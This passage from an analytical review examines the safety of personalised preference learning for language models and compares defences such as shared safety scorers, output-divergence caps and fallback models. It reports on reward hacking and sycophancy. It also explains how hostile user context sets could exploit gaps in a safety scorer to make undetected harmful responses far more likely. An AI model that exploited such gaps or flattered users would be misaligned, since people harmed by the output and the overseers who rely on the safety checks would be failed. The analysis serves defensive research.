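An overview table marks GPO and VPL, which were both in the comparison, as failing to avoid the tax. But the safety test used reward models fine-tuned separately for each user, so it is unclear what those two marks are based on. A lower score means that the reward model ranks unsafe responses above safe ones more often, but it doesn't measure how often a language model trained on those rewards would write unsafe ones.

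### No measurement of NP-BTL or NP-DPO

No published work seems to have measured harmful compliance or sycophancy in NP-BTL or NP-DPO. Ma and colleagues ran GPO and VPL on their benchmark, but to measure preference accuracy. The two largest sets of measurements of harmful compliance or sycophancy, by Guo and colleagues and by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, cover language models given personal information as text.

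A neural process may affect safety less than retrieved memories do. NP-DPO doesn't put facts about the user in the prompt, so the model can't use somebody's hiking trips to excuse a dangerous request. But Guo and colleagues also found that retrieved memories moved Qwen3-8B's internal activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. FiLM changes a language model's activations directly, so it could have the same effect without any text about the user.

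A fairly simple direct test would be to give NP-DPO the same harmful requests with many different context sets, including hostile ones, and compare its responses with those it writes when the context set is empty. The same procedure with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' messages would measure sycophancy.

### A constraint shared by all users

Cai and colleagues, who developed Meta Reward Modeling, warn that a reward model trained on one user's past choices may amplify extreme preferences. They also expect reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward, to be worse when the reward is learned from little feedback. They suggest adding safety constraints during training, or combining the personal reward with a shared safety model that filters or restricts responses.

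The second suggestion can give a bound. Let a shared scorer *h* give harmful responses 1 and harmless ones 0, and subtract λ*h* from every user's reward. If personal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of a detected harmful response by a factor of at most

$$\frac{e^{(1-\lambda)/\beta}}{1-p}$$

With λ = 1 this is almost exactly 1, even when β is 0.05. The shared penalty cancels the largest reward any user could assign to harm, so no context set can make detected harm more likely than under the reference policy. A larger λ makes it less likely.

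The weakness is that harm the scorer fails to detect carries no penalty. At β = 0.05, a policy could make such a response up to 485 million times as likely. If the reference policy produces an undetected harmful response once in a million times, the worst context set could raise the probability to 99.8%. Selecting among samples is much safer given the same error. If a filter removes the harmful responses it recognises from 16 samples and the adapted reward picks from the rest, the probability is at most 16 in a million.

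Scorers do make such errors. *Reward Auditor* (2025) tested reward models on altered versions of safety examples and found that nearly all the models were at high risk of failing. A shared scorer can also push every user's model towards bad behaviour. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria rewarded agreement with the user. They then trained a small Llama model on 20 values chosen because they seemed likely to have this effect. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria emphasised the value and 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite.

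A shared constraint can also make responses less helpful. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes training in which the reward for every user was an automatic judge's estimate of the probability that a response was safe. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the rate of successful attacks on Llama models fell to 4.0% and 15.3%. But all 15 saved versions of these models lost to the original on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding a reward for helpfulness on ordinary requests fixed this for Llama, with win rates of 59.4% and 53.2%, but not for Qwen.

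Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively*, instead build risk assessment into the personal reward model. Before giving a score, their model critiques each reasoning step for its fit with the user's wishes and its possible dangers. In their example, a user doesn't want to share their real-time location but wants to keep their family informed. A service that automatically sends a location when the user arrives respects the literal request, but it also builds up a log of the user's movements. A critique can catch this problem, while simply matching stated preferences would not. The critique makes the model more careful on the user's behalf, but a hostile context set could overcome any limit it provides.

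### An adapted part of limited size

Another approach is to vary only a small part of the model between users. However, the number of parameters in that part is a poor measure of how much the model's behaviour can change. In the test with helpfulness and honesty users, one number was enough to reverse every preference. Guo and colleagues interpret a single direction in a model's activations as representing harmful intent, so even a one-parameter adaptation could be dangerous if it moved activations along that direction.

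A limit on the outputs is more reliable. A system could run the general model and the adapted model side by side and allow each token's log-probability to differ between them by at most ε. With ε = 0.01 and responses of at most 200 tokens, no response could be more than 7.4 times as likely as under the general model, whatever happened inside the network. This requires running both models for every token.

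Such a limit applies equally to harmless and harmful preferences. Suppose a user wants a style that the general model uses in 1% of its responses. If the limit is a factor of 7.4, the adapted model could use that style in at most 7.4% of its responses. Choosing the best of 16 samples could raise the rate from 1% to at most 15%, even if the reward model predicted the user's preferences perfectly. Users whose preferences differ most from the general model's usual behaviour would therefore benefit least, although they have the most to gain from personalisation.

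### Falling back when uncertain

A system could also adapt only when it is confident about the user, and otherwise use the general model. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, notes that reward models are especially uncertain about inputs far from their training data. A fallback would be most useful for these inputs. NP-BTL could fall back on the reward function it learned from empty context sets.

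With an empty context set, NP-DPO doesn't revert to the original language model. All users share the changes that training made to the weights, so any harm from those changes would remain. A safe fallback needs a separate model that developers have tested for safety.

A rule that falls back to the general model when uncertainty is high also needs a trustworthy measure of that uncertainty, which the existing methods don't clearly provide. NP-BTL's embedding is a single point with no variance. In variational reward factorization, the estimated uncertainty shrinks with every additional choice, even one that contradicts earlier choices. A rule based on that estimate would send a new user with two ordinary choices to the general model and adapt fully to a user with 50 hostile ones.

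Uncertainty about a user's preference does not measure whether that preference is harmful. Ten consistent choices of harmful responses leave little doubt about what the user wants. A system could instead check whether the context set resembles those in training, which would catch some manipulated sets. But this check would also exclude people with unusual but harmless tastes, and it would miss harmful preferences that were common in the training data.

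Guo and colleagues tried a milder remedy that keeps the personal information. Their method looks for memories that might make a harmful request seem legitimate, then reminds the model not to use them as a justification. With GPT-4o mini, this reduced harmful compliance from 28.7% to 19.6% in one memory system, below the 23.1% for the model without memory. The assistant's score for using its memories correctly hardly changed. In another memory system, compliance fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, but that score also fell by almost a fifth. The model without memory received no comparable reminder, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from countering the memories rather than from general caution.

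### Wide adaptation or narrow limits

Gârbacea argues for wide adaptation within safety constraints that apply to everyone. When everyone shares one model, a user with minority preferences for formality, level of detail and style gets responses that are wrong for them in all three ways. She says personalisation helps these users without harming the majority, and cites improvements of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. She also argues that personalisation respects people's right to decide what they value. She acknowledges risks such as manipulation and filter bubbles but considers them manageable.

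The claim that nobody loses is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' tests, in which harmless personal information made the assistants comply with harmful requests more often. Harm from such requests can reach people who never used the assistant. Gârbacea's own argument also has a difficulty. She maintains that no way of combining many people's preferences is neutral between values, but then a constraint that applies to everyone can't be neutral either, because somebody has to decide what counts as harmful, and people disagree about that too.

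In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk and colleagues treated safe bounds as a policy question. They set out the benefits and risks of personalised language models and proposed a framework with three tiers of restrictions and requirements. They wanted to keep regulation from lagging behind the technology, but acknowledged that the framework would be hard to enforce, partly because nobody knew how companies would implement personalisation. That uncertainty matters because a cap on harmful responses is much easier to guarantee when a system selects among a general model's samples than when it changes the model's activations.

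The case for strict limits on adaptation is strongest where a user's choices don't provide the evidence needed to justify a change. Choices can show that somebody likes technical detail, but not that the person is a doctor or that giving them dangerous information would be safe. A few choices are therefore a reasonable basis for changing tone, length or level of detail, but a poor one for relaxing a safety rule. It is harder to decide whether honesty should adapt to a user's choices, because some people will sincerely prefer to hear that they are right.

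Adaptation has usually improved accuracy on real people's choices by a few percentage points at most. Gains of that size don't justify letting ten choices alter a model's safety limits, especially when nobody has measured how NP-DPO handles harmful requests. For now, the most defensible design is to let a neural process choose among responses that a tested general model has written and a shared filter has approved. This would lose some personalisation for users with rare tastes, and the filter would still reflect somebody's judgment about what is harmful.
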